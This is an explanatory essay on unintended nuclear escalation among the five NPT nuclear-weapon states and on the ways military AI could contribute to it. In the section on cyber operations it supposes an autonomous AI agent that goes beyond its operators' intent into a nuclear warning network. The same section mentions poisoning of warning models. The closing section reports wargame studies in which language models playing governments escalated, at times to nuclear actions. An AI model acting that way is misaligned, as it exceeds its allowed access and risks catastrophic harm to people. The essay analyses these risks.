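# Crisis Communication and Inadvertent Escalation from Military AI among the Five Nuclear-Weapon States

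## The five nuclear-weapon states and the problem of unintended escalation

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5) are the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. They are also the only nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because each had tested a nuclear device before 1967. All five are now putting artificial intelligence into military systems that watch for attacks, select targets, operate in computer networks or steer uncrewed vehicles. The worry is that a fault in one of these systems, or a rival's misreading of its actions, could cause an escalation that no government wanted. Most of that worry predates AI. During the Cold War, strategists developed the vocabulary for it and governments created many of the remedies.

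### The five states and their arsenals

Under the NPT, the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the five nuclear-weapon states promised in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. In *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025), Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, accuses all five of "studiously ignoring" that duty. The treaty's periodic review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed final document, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The five still meet to discuss doctrine and risk in a series of consultations called the P5 Process.

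*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives the best public estimates of the five states' arsenals. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile is all the warheads a state could use, whether deployed or stored. Retired warheads are those awaiting dismantling.

| Estimated warheads, January 2026 | Deployed | Stored | Stockpile | Retired | Total |
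|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |

These numbers are becoming less certain. The British government said in 2021 that it would stop publishing its warhead numbers, and President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would do the same and would enlarge its arsenal. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads rests partly on US intelligence reports and private remarks by US officials, and Kristensen and Korda attach "considerable uncertainty" to it.

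The risk of unintended escalation depends more on how many warheads are ready to launch than on how many exist. Worldwide, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. China long stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a hasty launch nearly impossible, but it may be changing that practice.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

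Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Most of the difficulty arises because the sides can disagree about what is significant. Some thresholds, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, mean much the same to everyone, but others matter greatly to one side and go unnoticed by the other.

In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany did this in 1917 when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy and accepting the risk of war with the United States.

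Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command drove into North Korea. Officials in Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Chinese leaders had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that the warning had failed. China then sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years. Even decades later, it was hard to identify the threshold that had been crossed. Historians long assumed that the trigger was the advance towards the Yalu river on the Chinese border, but later work in Chinese records suggests that it was the crossing of the 38th parallel, well to the south.

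Accidental escalation follows from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

These kinds of escalation need different remedies. Threats can deter a government from escalating on purpose, but not from taking a step it does not realize is escalatory. Someone has to warn it before it acts. After an accident, the state responsible needs to explain that it was an error and show how others can confirm this. Both unintended kinds therefore call for communication, but at different times, and a channel that suits one may do little for the other.

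The American political scientist Barry Posen gave the classic account of inadvertent escalation. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that the pressures of a major conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". His example was a war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. NATO would have had ordinary military reasons to destroy Soviet air-defence radars and to hunt Soviet submarines in the Arctic, some of which carried the ballistic missiles on which Soviet retaliation depended. As they lost both warning and retaliatory forces, Soviet leaders might have feared an American first strike and considered using nuclear weapons while they still could. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) treated such pressure as a natural part of conventional war by land, sea or air, which can arise without a mindless accident or any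 preference for using nuclear weapons.

Each side could reduce the risk of unintended escalation by explaining its sensitivities in advance, but this is difficult because it can mean revealing vulnerabilities to an adversary. The Soviet government, for example, could hardly have sent NATO the same information about the vulnerability of its submarines that an American academic could publish in an article.

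Not everyone thinks the danger is large. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair reason to doubt that a collision at sea would lead straight to war, but it is less relevant to the cases above. Chinese leaders authorised their intervention in Korea, and the Soviet leaders in Posen's scenario would have authorised a launch. The problem in 1950 was that Washington did not understand what its own advance would provoke.

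### Entanglement and nuclear command

In Posen's submarine example, NATO could not fight a conventional war without involving nuclear forces. The overlap between conventional and nuclear war has since grown, most of all in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. NC3 includes satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, radars that track the missile in flight, command posts, and the transmitters that carry orders to submarines and silos. These systems already use some AI. Kristensen and Korda report the working assumption that its main uses are in support, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, and not in launch authority or advice during a crisis.

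Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, links or bases by nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, use the term more broadly to include conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. They cite American early-warning satellites, which watch for nuclear attack and also cue defences against conventional missiles, and Russian early-warning radars, which also track objects in space. They also cite China's DF-26 missile, which can reportedly carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some Chinese missile bases that are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades.

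In a conventional war, each side would have good reason to strike such targets. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls these strikes "incidental attacks" when the attacker wants to weaken the enemy's conventional operations but also damages its nuclear command system. Acton and colleagues describe several ways the conflict could then escalate.

One path to unintended escalation is crisis instability, in which a state comes to fear for the survival of its nuclear forces. Suppose the United States destroys a Russian early-warning radar to protect its own satellites. Russian commanders could take this for the start of an attack on their missiles and disperse their mobile launchers to save them. American officials might then read the dispersal as preparation for nuclear use, even though each side saw its own actions as defensive.

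Misinterpreted warning means wrongly concluding that a nuclear attack is on its way. *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, an interview published by the US foundation Ploughshares, gives the example of Russia attacking American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past defences in Europe, which looks to Washington like preparation for nuclear war.

American planners might act even if they did not expect a nuclear attack soon. US strategy includes "damage limitation", which means destroying as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible if a war turns nuclear. That would require excellent sensors and communications, particularly for finding mobile missiles. A government that saw it was losing these systems might decide to act while it could still limit damage. Acton and colleagues call this the damage-limitation window.

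Cyber operations add to this uncertainty, since the victim may mistake code that only collects intelligence for code meant to disable the system. Acton and colleagues found in 2018 that officials and experts in China and Russia did not generally regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They argued that this belief itself raises the risk, because leaders who hold it will tend to assume the worst about ambiguous events.

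The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* takes the opposite view. It argues that the United States and others have struck dual-capable systems without setting off a nuclear war, and that an attacker may hold back because it cannot tell what it would be hitting ("deterrence through entanglement"). Two recent events give this some support. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in 2025. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Entanglement does not lead to nuclear use by itself. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders could not mistake the raid for the start of a Ukrainian first strike, and the India-Pakistan conflict was brief. No nuclear power has yet disabled another's early-warning system in the middle of a war,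 which is the case that worries Acton most.

### The time available for a decision

A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia or China and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the target's coast may take only 10 to 15 minutes. These times are approximate and vary with range and trajectory.

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before the first warhead lands. (Many writers use "launch under attack" for much the same thing.) The case for it is clearest for missiles in fixed silos, which a state may lose if it waits. But a government could also launch in response to a false alarm.

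Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. For a 30-minute flight, that leaves around 26 minutes. If the alert took as long for a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight, about six minutes would remain. In that time radar operators must confirm the attack, officers must brief the leader, the leader must decide, and the order must reach the missiles. A translated exchange with the other government would be hard to fit into those six minutes, so most of the useful communication has to happen earlier.

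Russia and the United States guard against false alarms by requiring two independent kinds of sensor, in practice satellites and radars, to report the same attack. Entanglement threatens this safeguard because a conventional strike on the satellites removes one of the two checks. Acton and colleagues suggest that Russia might respond to such a strike by starting the launch sequence for its missiles, so that it could fire at very short notice if its radars then detected an attack or were also lost.

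China appears to be building a similar system. The US Defense Department calls the Chinese approach "early warning counterstrike" and says China has deployed at least three satellites for it. In 2019, Acton thought China was more likely to adopt such a posture temporarily during a crisis than to maintain it day to day. Britain and France need such a system less because they rely mainly on submarines that an attacker would struggle to find.

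### The tools, and what is left of them

Governments have tried several kinds of remedy, which differ in what they oblige anybody to do.

- A **hotline** is a dedicated link between governments or militaries, kept ready for crises. The first connected Moscow and Washington, after muddled messages had made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more dangerous. Chatham House, the British policy institute, cautions that such links work only if both sides want a way out.
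- A **notification duty** requires a state to tell another about a specified event, such as a missile test, usually in advance.
- A **rule of conduct** governs how forces behave when they meet, for example how close two warships may come.
- A **declaratory pledge** is a public promise about what a state will or will not do with its weapons.
- An **arms-control treaty** sets binding limits on the weapons themselves.

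Diplomats often group the first four as confidence-building measures, which are steps that make a state's actions easier for others to interpret correctly. They also use the term strategic risk reduction for anything that lowers the chance of nuclear use, whether or not it cuts the number of weapons.

Some measures need verification more than others. Treaty limits need it most, because a state that cheated in secret would gain an advantage. States can partly check notifications and rules of conduct without special arrangements, since early-warning satellites will detect a missile test whether or not anyone announced it, and a captain knows when another ship has come too close. A hotline has no limit to verify, though the recipient still has to decide whether a message is true. Inspections cannot verify China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, because it concerns a future decision.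 China repeated the pledge in a white paper of November 2025. Acton and colleagues report that almost all Chinese analysts place great trust in it and that foreign officials are more sceptical.

New START, the most heavily verified of these tools, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Signed in 2010, it was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data, though Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries can now add warheads to missiles they already have. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia's land-based missiles could carry about 1,092 warheads but were loaded with about 892. Just before the US-Chinese summit in September 2026, Kimball (2026) judged in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration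 had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the treaty expired.

Some older commitments between Washington and Moscow remain. Countryman described the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War as still in effect in March 2025. In it, the two countries promise to consult during crises and to refrain from threatening or using force against each other, each other's allies or third countries where this could endanger peace. The wording is broad, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that it restrains little in practice. Separate agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and notice of ballistic missile launches (1988) did not lapse with New START, but like the 1973 agreement, they do not limit weapons.

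## How AI-enabled systems could start an escalation nobody intended

Unintended escalation involving AI would probably follow the same steps as escalation without it. A system receives some input, the system or a person misreads it, and a government responds to the misreading. AI could be involved in any of these steps. Only one possible path, a false warning of missile attack, has a long documented record with nuclear forces. The evidence for the others is mostly conventional accidents, computer intrusions and expert argument.

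Experts disagree about how much AI nuclear command systems already contain. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. But participants at a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), assumed that some NC3 components already used AI. The disagreement may partly reflect different definitions of NC3. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. He considers AI in those sensors and networks almost certain, and warns that leaders may not know it has shaped the information they receive.

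### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In 1979 NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, analysed data from America's warning satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts. When something looked odd, duty officers held a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

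*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America in the eighteen months to June 1980, or about two a week. They held another 3,703 on routine matters. Only four cases led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

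The most serious of the four began on 9 November 1979. Software that simulated a Soviet missile attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning displays. The simulated attack appeared simultaneously at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Press reports blamed someone who had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified documents, calls it a distortion and says NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced.

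The warning centre then checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists says staff were sceptical from the start because tensions with Moscow were low. The National Security Archive, however, describes relations as already difficult, so it is hard to know how much the political mood contributed to their scepticism.

Washington and Moscow communicated about the error only afterwards. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a private complaint about the danger of such errors. He was most worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning at the time. The US replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow answered that this reply was not satisfactory. A plain account of the fault and the repair would have done Washington little harm and would probably have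 reassured Soviet leaders more.

Seven months later, a faulty chip at NORAD began replacing zeros with 2s in the messages that gave the number of incoming missiles. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command ordered its alert crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post judged the data false within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Engineers then changed the software to recognise the error if it happened again. When it did, on 6 June, the new software did not immediately identify it, as the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, acknowledges.

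Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. In 1985 GAO, the congressional audit office, told a committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be right, because starting engines is still far short of launching a missile. But an adversary who saw bombers preparing to take off would not have known why.

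The outcome of the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 depended much more on one person. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided this was probably an error and did not report an attack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that Petrov doubted the alarm because an American attack with only five missiles seemed unlikely and he knew the system was relatively untested. The satellite system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a computer program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed. Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him.

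In the American cases, independent sensors provided most of the evidence that the alarms were false. Petrov relied on his idea of what an American attack would look like, which was not in the satellite data. That idea was reasonable but could have been wrong, since an attacker hoping to kill the Soviet leadership by surprise might have started with a handful of missiles.

### What an alarm is worth

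Petrov's doubts also made statistical sense. How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on both the quality of the sensors and the likelihood of an attack before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the prior, or base rate.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks (a sensitivity of 0.99) and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without an attack. Suppose also that an attack is under way in one period in a million. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

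(sensitivity × prior) ÷ (sensitivity × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior))

Over a billion periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also produce about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be for real attacks.

If a crisis raised the prior to 1 in 1,000, a million periods would again include 1,000 attacks and 990 correct alarms, but only about 100 false ones. An alarm from the same equipment would then be correct about 91% of the time.

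The officers in the second case have the same quality of sensors but more reason to expect an attack, and that expectation may itself rest on a mistake. If reassurance from the other government justified lowering the prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the figure of 91% would fall to about 9%. Communication before an alarm can therefore be more useful than communication during it, when a denial carries little weight because a government that really had launched an attack would deny it too.

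A second warning system helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose both systems have the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and each detects or misses real attacks independently of the other. How much the second system helps then depends on how often both give a false alarm together.

| How often the second system shares a false alarm of the first | Chance of a real attack if both sound, prior 1 in a million | Same, prior 1 in 1,000 |
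|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent) | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 time in 100 | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1 time in 10 | 9% | 99% |
| Every time | 1% | 91% |

Two alarms that always make the same errors are no more reliable than one, and in calm conditions even a small overlap in their errors removes most of the reassurance a second alarm provides.

During a crisis, an independent second system is most useful because it may not repeat the first system's false alarm. If the first system sounds an alarm and the independent one does not, the chance of a real attack falls from 91% to about 9%. A second system that shares the first one's fault will also sound the alarm, so the officers lose this protection without knowing it.

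In the false alarm of November 1979, several command posts saw the same attack on their screens, but their agreement did not confirm it, because all their data came from one source. The radars provided an independent check. Hart and Goldwater explain that radars detect something other than the heat that satellites detect, so whatever causes a false satellite warning is less likely to cause a false radar warning.

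AI could weaken this arrangement even if every sensor stayed in place. Two models trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be no more reliable than that of the screens in 1979. A single model that combined satellite and radar data into one score could also hide a disagreement between them. Showing operators each sensor's result separately would be safer, even if the combined score were more accurate on average.

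### Would AI make false alarms less likely?

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who wrote one of the background papers in the Federation of American Scientists report, notes that the US warning system's processing of infrared and radar data is already highly automated. AI could compare new detections with records of past launches and quickly add intelligence about an adversary's readiness. Long judges the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the existing risk. Messmer, of Chatham House, thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

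This is a strong argument for careful use of AI. Hart and Goldwater describe natural phenomena that repeatedly produced infrared signals resembling launches, and pattern recognition does well at sorting signals of this kind. But Long and Messmer offer expert judgements, not test results, and the old false alarms suggest that much would depend on the kind of error.

A model trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the sunlight that fooled the Soviet system in 1983. But the satellites were new, so there would have been few images to train it on, and the existing filter had failed. The June 1980 fault did not call for AI. Afterwards, NORAD added checks on its outgoing messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

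The 1979 case would have been the hardest for an AI filter. No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so developers would have to train a model largely on simulations, and the false data in 1979 was also a simulation. A model given only the pattern of the attack might have classified it as real with high confidence, while one with access to the radar data might have detected the contradiction within seconds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) describes a much simpler remedy, in which NORAD built a site for testing software away from the live system.

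The shortage of real examples also limits AI advice in a crisis. Messmer argues that a model trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) add in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that AI could increase fears of a false negative, a real attack that the system fails to report. A filter strict enough to remove every reflection might also remove a real launch. Governments that worry about this will prefer sensitive systems and accept more false alarms.

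Human supervision is the usual answer to these problems, but it can fail through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Su and colleagues describe how operators may come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement. Shanahan expects the tendency to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress. Reducing false alarms could make the bias worse. If AI made the system in the illustration produce a tenth as many false alarms, about 91% of its alarms in calm conditions would still be false, but they would be so rare that operators would have little practice in doubting them.

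The bias toward trusting machines is not universal. In an exercise that Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues ran and described in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), players had more confidence in human sources than in machines. Petrov was right to distrust his warning system because it was a poor one. But too little trust is also a problem, because an operator who ignores a good system also ignores its correct report that nothing is happening. Operators should know when a system tends to fail, which is difficult if it has never faced the event it was built to detect.

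Messages between governments can remove some causes of false warning. One of the four threat assessment conferences followed a Soviet training exercise in March 1980, when the projected path of one of four submarine-launched missiles appeared to reach the United States. Advance notice would have given American officers an innocent explanation. No message from Moscow could have prevented the failures inside NORAD's computers, but Washington could have quickly told Moscow that the resulting alert was a mistake.

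### Faster analysis and shorter decisions

Even an accurate AI system could contribute to escalation if it rushed its users. During the Carter administration, William Odom, a military aide in the White House, heard that a submarine had apparently launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". The report was a false alarm. Faster analysis would have given him a little more time, which is the strongest argument for using AI to analyze warnings.

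AI may save time without giving leaders longer to decide. A state that fears losing its missiles may use better warning from AI to adopt launch on warning, a quicker and riskier posture that would be impossible with slow or unreliable sensors. Su and colleagues discuss this incentive and cite Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's Rocket Force, who said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes". They also note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the early-warning improvements behind such postures.

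One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that delay can be calming, because diplomacy through human channels is slower and more restrained. The US Defense Department's "AI-first" strategy encourages speed. Whether delay or speed prevails will depend less on the software than on whether commanders treat an early recommendation as a reason to act early.

The shortest decision time recorded here comes from a conflict outside the P5. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. This is a politician's account, but if it is roughly right, no hotline could have helped once the missile was in the air. The governments could have reduced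 the danger only beforehand, by keeping such missiles away from such targets or by deciding not to retaliate before a warhead landed.

Short warning times and rushed officers are well documented. That AI has yet shortened a nuclear decision in a real crisis is conjecture.

### Uncrewed craft and mistaken targets

Suppose an uncrewed vessel collides with another state's warship after a navigation fault. The warship's captain has no crew to hail and has to guess whether somebody ordered the collision. If the captain fires, the vessel's owner may think the attack was unprovoked, especially if the radio link has failed and the owner does not know about the collision.

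*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) describes an extreme version of such a case, in a fictional war set in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. Chinese software classifies the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's systems classify these moves as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missiles. A limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

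Fiction of this kind helps identify where an escalation could be interrupted, but it provides little evidence of how likely that escalation is. Johnson's story depends on governments giving software a great deal of freedom and then, over two days, passing up every opportunity to stop. Real leaders might also find it easier to accept the loss of an uncrewed vessel than the deaths of sailors.

Machines and their operators do misidentify targets. Messmer recalls that American Patriot air-defence systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even though human operators were involved. Those aircraft belonged to the United States and its allies, who had no reason to suspect a hidden motive. If the aircraft had been Russian or Chinese, Washington would have had to persuade a suspicious government that the shootdowns were accidental.

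Communication can help more here than on most other paths to escalation. The collision does not threaten anybody's nuclear forces, so there is usually time to talk, and both governments may want to avoid escalation. The vessel's owner can quickly say that it did not order the collision and provide the navigation data. But a state could also call a deliberate provocation a malfunction. The owner's explanation will be easier to believe if it has a record of reporting its accidents honestly and both sides had agreed beforehand how uncrewed craft should behave.

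### Cyber operations that reach the wrong network

Intruders have already got into well-protected systems. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software that compromised Iranian nuclear centrifuges in 2010 even though the plant's computers were physically cut off from outside networks. They also cite the 2020 SolarWinds hack as a warning that attackers can go through contractors. Neither operation used the kind of AI available now, and neither caused a nuclear crisis.

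An attacker could also corrupt the training data of a warning or decision-support model so that it fails in a way its owners do not notice. An AI agent (software that pursues a goal over many steps without approval at each one) could go further than its operators intended. Shanahan thinks enforcing prohibitions on agents will be much harder than directing them towards particular tasks.

Suppose a government sends an autonomous AI agent to collect intelligence from a conventional military network, and the agent follows a link from there into a nuclear warning system. The defenders find it during a crisis and conclude that somebody is trying to disable the system before an attack. Acton and colleagues saw this ambiguity between spying and preparing an attack in cyber operations generally, but with an autonomous agent, the government that sent it may not even know that its code is in the warning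 system.

Requiring a person to approve each move into a new network could break this chain, but it would remove much of the speed that made the agent attractive. A message between the two governments would be harder to arrange, because the attacker would have to confess to espionage and give up its access, while the defender would have to reveal what it had found. Even an honest confession could not prove that the code was harmless. Governments would do better to agree in peacetime to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks, though they could not easily verify each other's compliance.

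The intrusions are documented, but these works contain no public evidence of an AI agent entering a nuclear command network, so the nuclear consequences are conjecture.

### Forged statements, recordings and orders

Shanahan warns that an adversary could forge audio or video of a leader making a statement in a crisis. The adversary could also use language models to produce disinformation aimed at the public, at internal military communications or at the signs intelligence officers watch for warning of an attack. He gives no example of a forgery that has affected a nuclear decision.

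A forged video of a president ordering a launch would probably not cause one, because military crews require coded authentication. A more plausible danger is that an adversary raises its alert level after a fake recording appears to show a leader preparing for war. The government whose leader was impersonated might then respond to the adversary's real force movements without having heard the recording.

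The 1979 false alarm at NORAD is a partial precedent for a crisis caused by a forged recording. Nobody intended to deceive NORAD, but people trusted realistic false data because it appeared on a genuine display, and aircraft took off in response. The safeguard against a forged recording is to check its origin through a separate channel before acting on it.

Direct communication suits this problem well because the impersonated government wants to disown the statement and the other government can ask whether it is real. But if forgers can imitate a leader's voice, an ordinary telephone call cannot confirm who is speaking, so the link needs its own authentication. Wehsener and colleagues also describe a "liar's dividend". Once forgeries are common, a government can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and a truthful denial becomes harder to believe.

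### Tracking missiles and submarines

AI might also cause an escalation even when it works as intended. Mobile launchers and submarines protect a state's ability to retaliate only while an enemy cannot find them all. If AI could combine satellite images, sonar and other data to follow them continuously, their owner might fear losing them to an attack. That fear starts the crisis instability described earlier, in which one side disperses its launchers to protect them and the other mistakes this for preparation to fire them.

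A state hunting a rival's submarines might cause escalation without sinking any, unlike in Posen's scenario. Shanahan argues that the mere belief that a rival is putting AI into its nuclear command, or reducing human oversight of it, could be destabilising. The same seems likely to be true of the belief that a rival is tracking one's submarines.

Concern about this is widespread. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for finding mobile launchers. A House of Lords committee made a similar point about retaliatory forces in 2023. The United States, the country other states fear most in this field, has the same worry about its own forces. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, argued that AI and better sensors threatened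 the US submarine fleet, and proposed road-mobile missiles as insurance.

These are mostly predictions, and they do not show that any state can track a rival's whole force. Tracking only part of it might make little difference if enough weapons would survive an attack. Shanahan acknowledges that better sensing could even help stability by making arms-control agreements easier to verify.

Communication can do little to ease a state's fear that a rival can track its nuclear forces. A government that says it cannot find the other side's submarines will not convince anyone, and it cannot prove the claim without exposing its own secrets. Messages are more useful for explaining visible reactions to that fear. A state that disperses its launchers can say that it is protecting them and has no plan to fire, although its rival will have reason to doubt that too. Removing the fear would require states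 to limit tracking or make their forces harder to find, which takes years.

### Automated systems that react to each other

The last path combines several of the others. One side's system recommends a higher alert, the other side's system detects the change and recommends a response, and the first system treats that response as evidence for its original recommendation. This can happen without either system malfunctioning, because each may be following sensible instructions that nobody tested against the other's.

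People asked about unintended escalation long before modern AI. According to the National Security Archive, after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start a "chain reaction". An unnamed defence official would not rule this out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

Automation might change how strongly and how quickly states respond to each other. Suppose each side's response is 1.2 times as strong as the move that provoked it. The tenth response will be about six times as strong as the first move. Leaders have ten days to notice the pattern and stop if each response takes a day, but only ten minutes if each takes a minute. If each response were only 0.8 times as strong as the move before it, the exchange would fade away at either speed. Automation is dangerous here if it makes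 responses stronger than the moves that provoked them, or if it leaves no time to correct that tendency.

In Johnson's second fictional scenario, set during a war over Taiwan, an American ship's AI system mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance drone swarm for an attack and strikes first. Chinese systems classify the strike as deliberate escalation and recommend retaliation, including a limited nuclear demonstration. The decision takes effect before human operators fully understand the situation.

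That last step is the least certain. The nearest real precedent is Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that became operational in the 1980s. If nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the leaders before they could respond. Long thinks that a ruler with the same fear, and no trusted successor, might one day find AI attractive for the same purpose. But Perimeter was meant for use after a nuclear attack, so it is not evidence that a state would let software begin a nuclear war.

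People can interrupt the exchange if they control the steps that make it worse, such as moving missiles or firing first. A pause before each of these steps would give officers time to check the original signal and contact the other side. Each government could then use a hotline to explain which of its moves were automatic and agree to stop them. Without the pause, a hotline message might arrive after several more rounds of responses and describe a situation that no longer existed.

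## What wargames and experiments show about AI and escalation

Because researchers cannot experiment on a real crisis between nuclear powers, they use wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders, and survey experiments, in which different groups answer slightly different versions of the same question. In several recent wargames, the players have been large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

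A language model playing a president is very different from a warning system that sorts infrared signals, so these games are poor evidence about false alarms. They are better evidence about what a model might recommend to an official in a crisis and how much the official might trust it. Wargames with human players also have weaknesses. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games push players to act in a way that real life does not. They also find that most wargames described as analytic lack the controls and statistics of a proper experiment.

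### Language models playing governments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which eight copies of the same model played eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a country could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They did not tell the models that this was a simulation.

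The researchers scored each action by its severity, from −2 for a de-escalatory step to 60 for a nuclear one. For every model and starting scenario, the average score was higher at the end than at the beginning, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose most, from about 10 to 26 in the calm scenario. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

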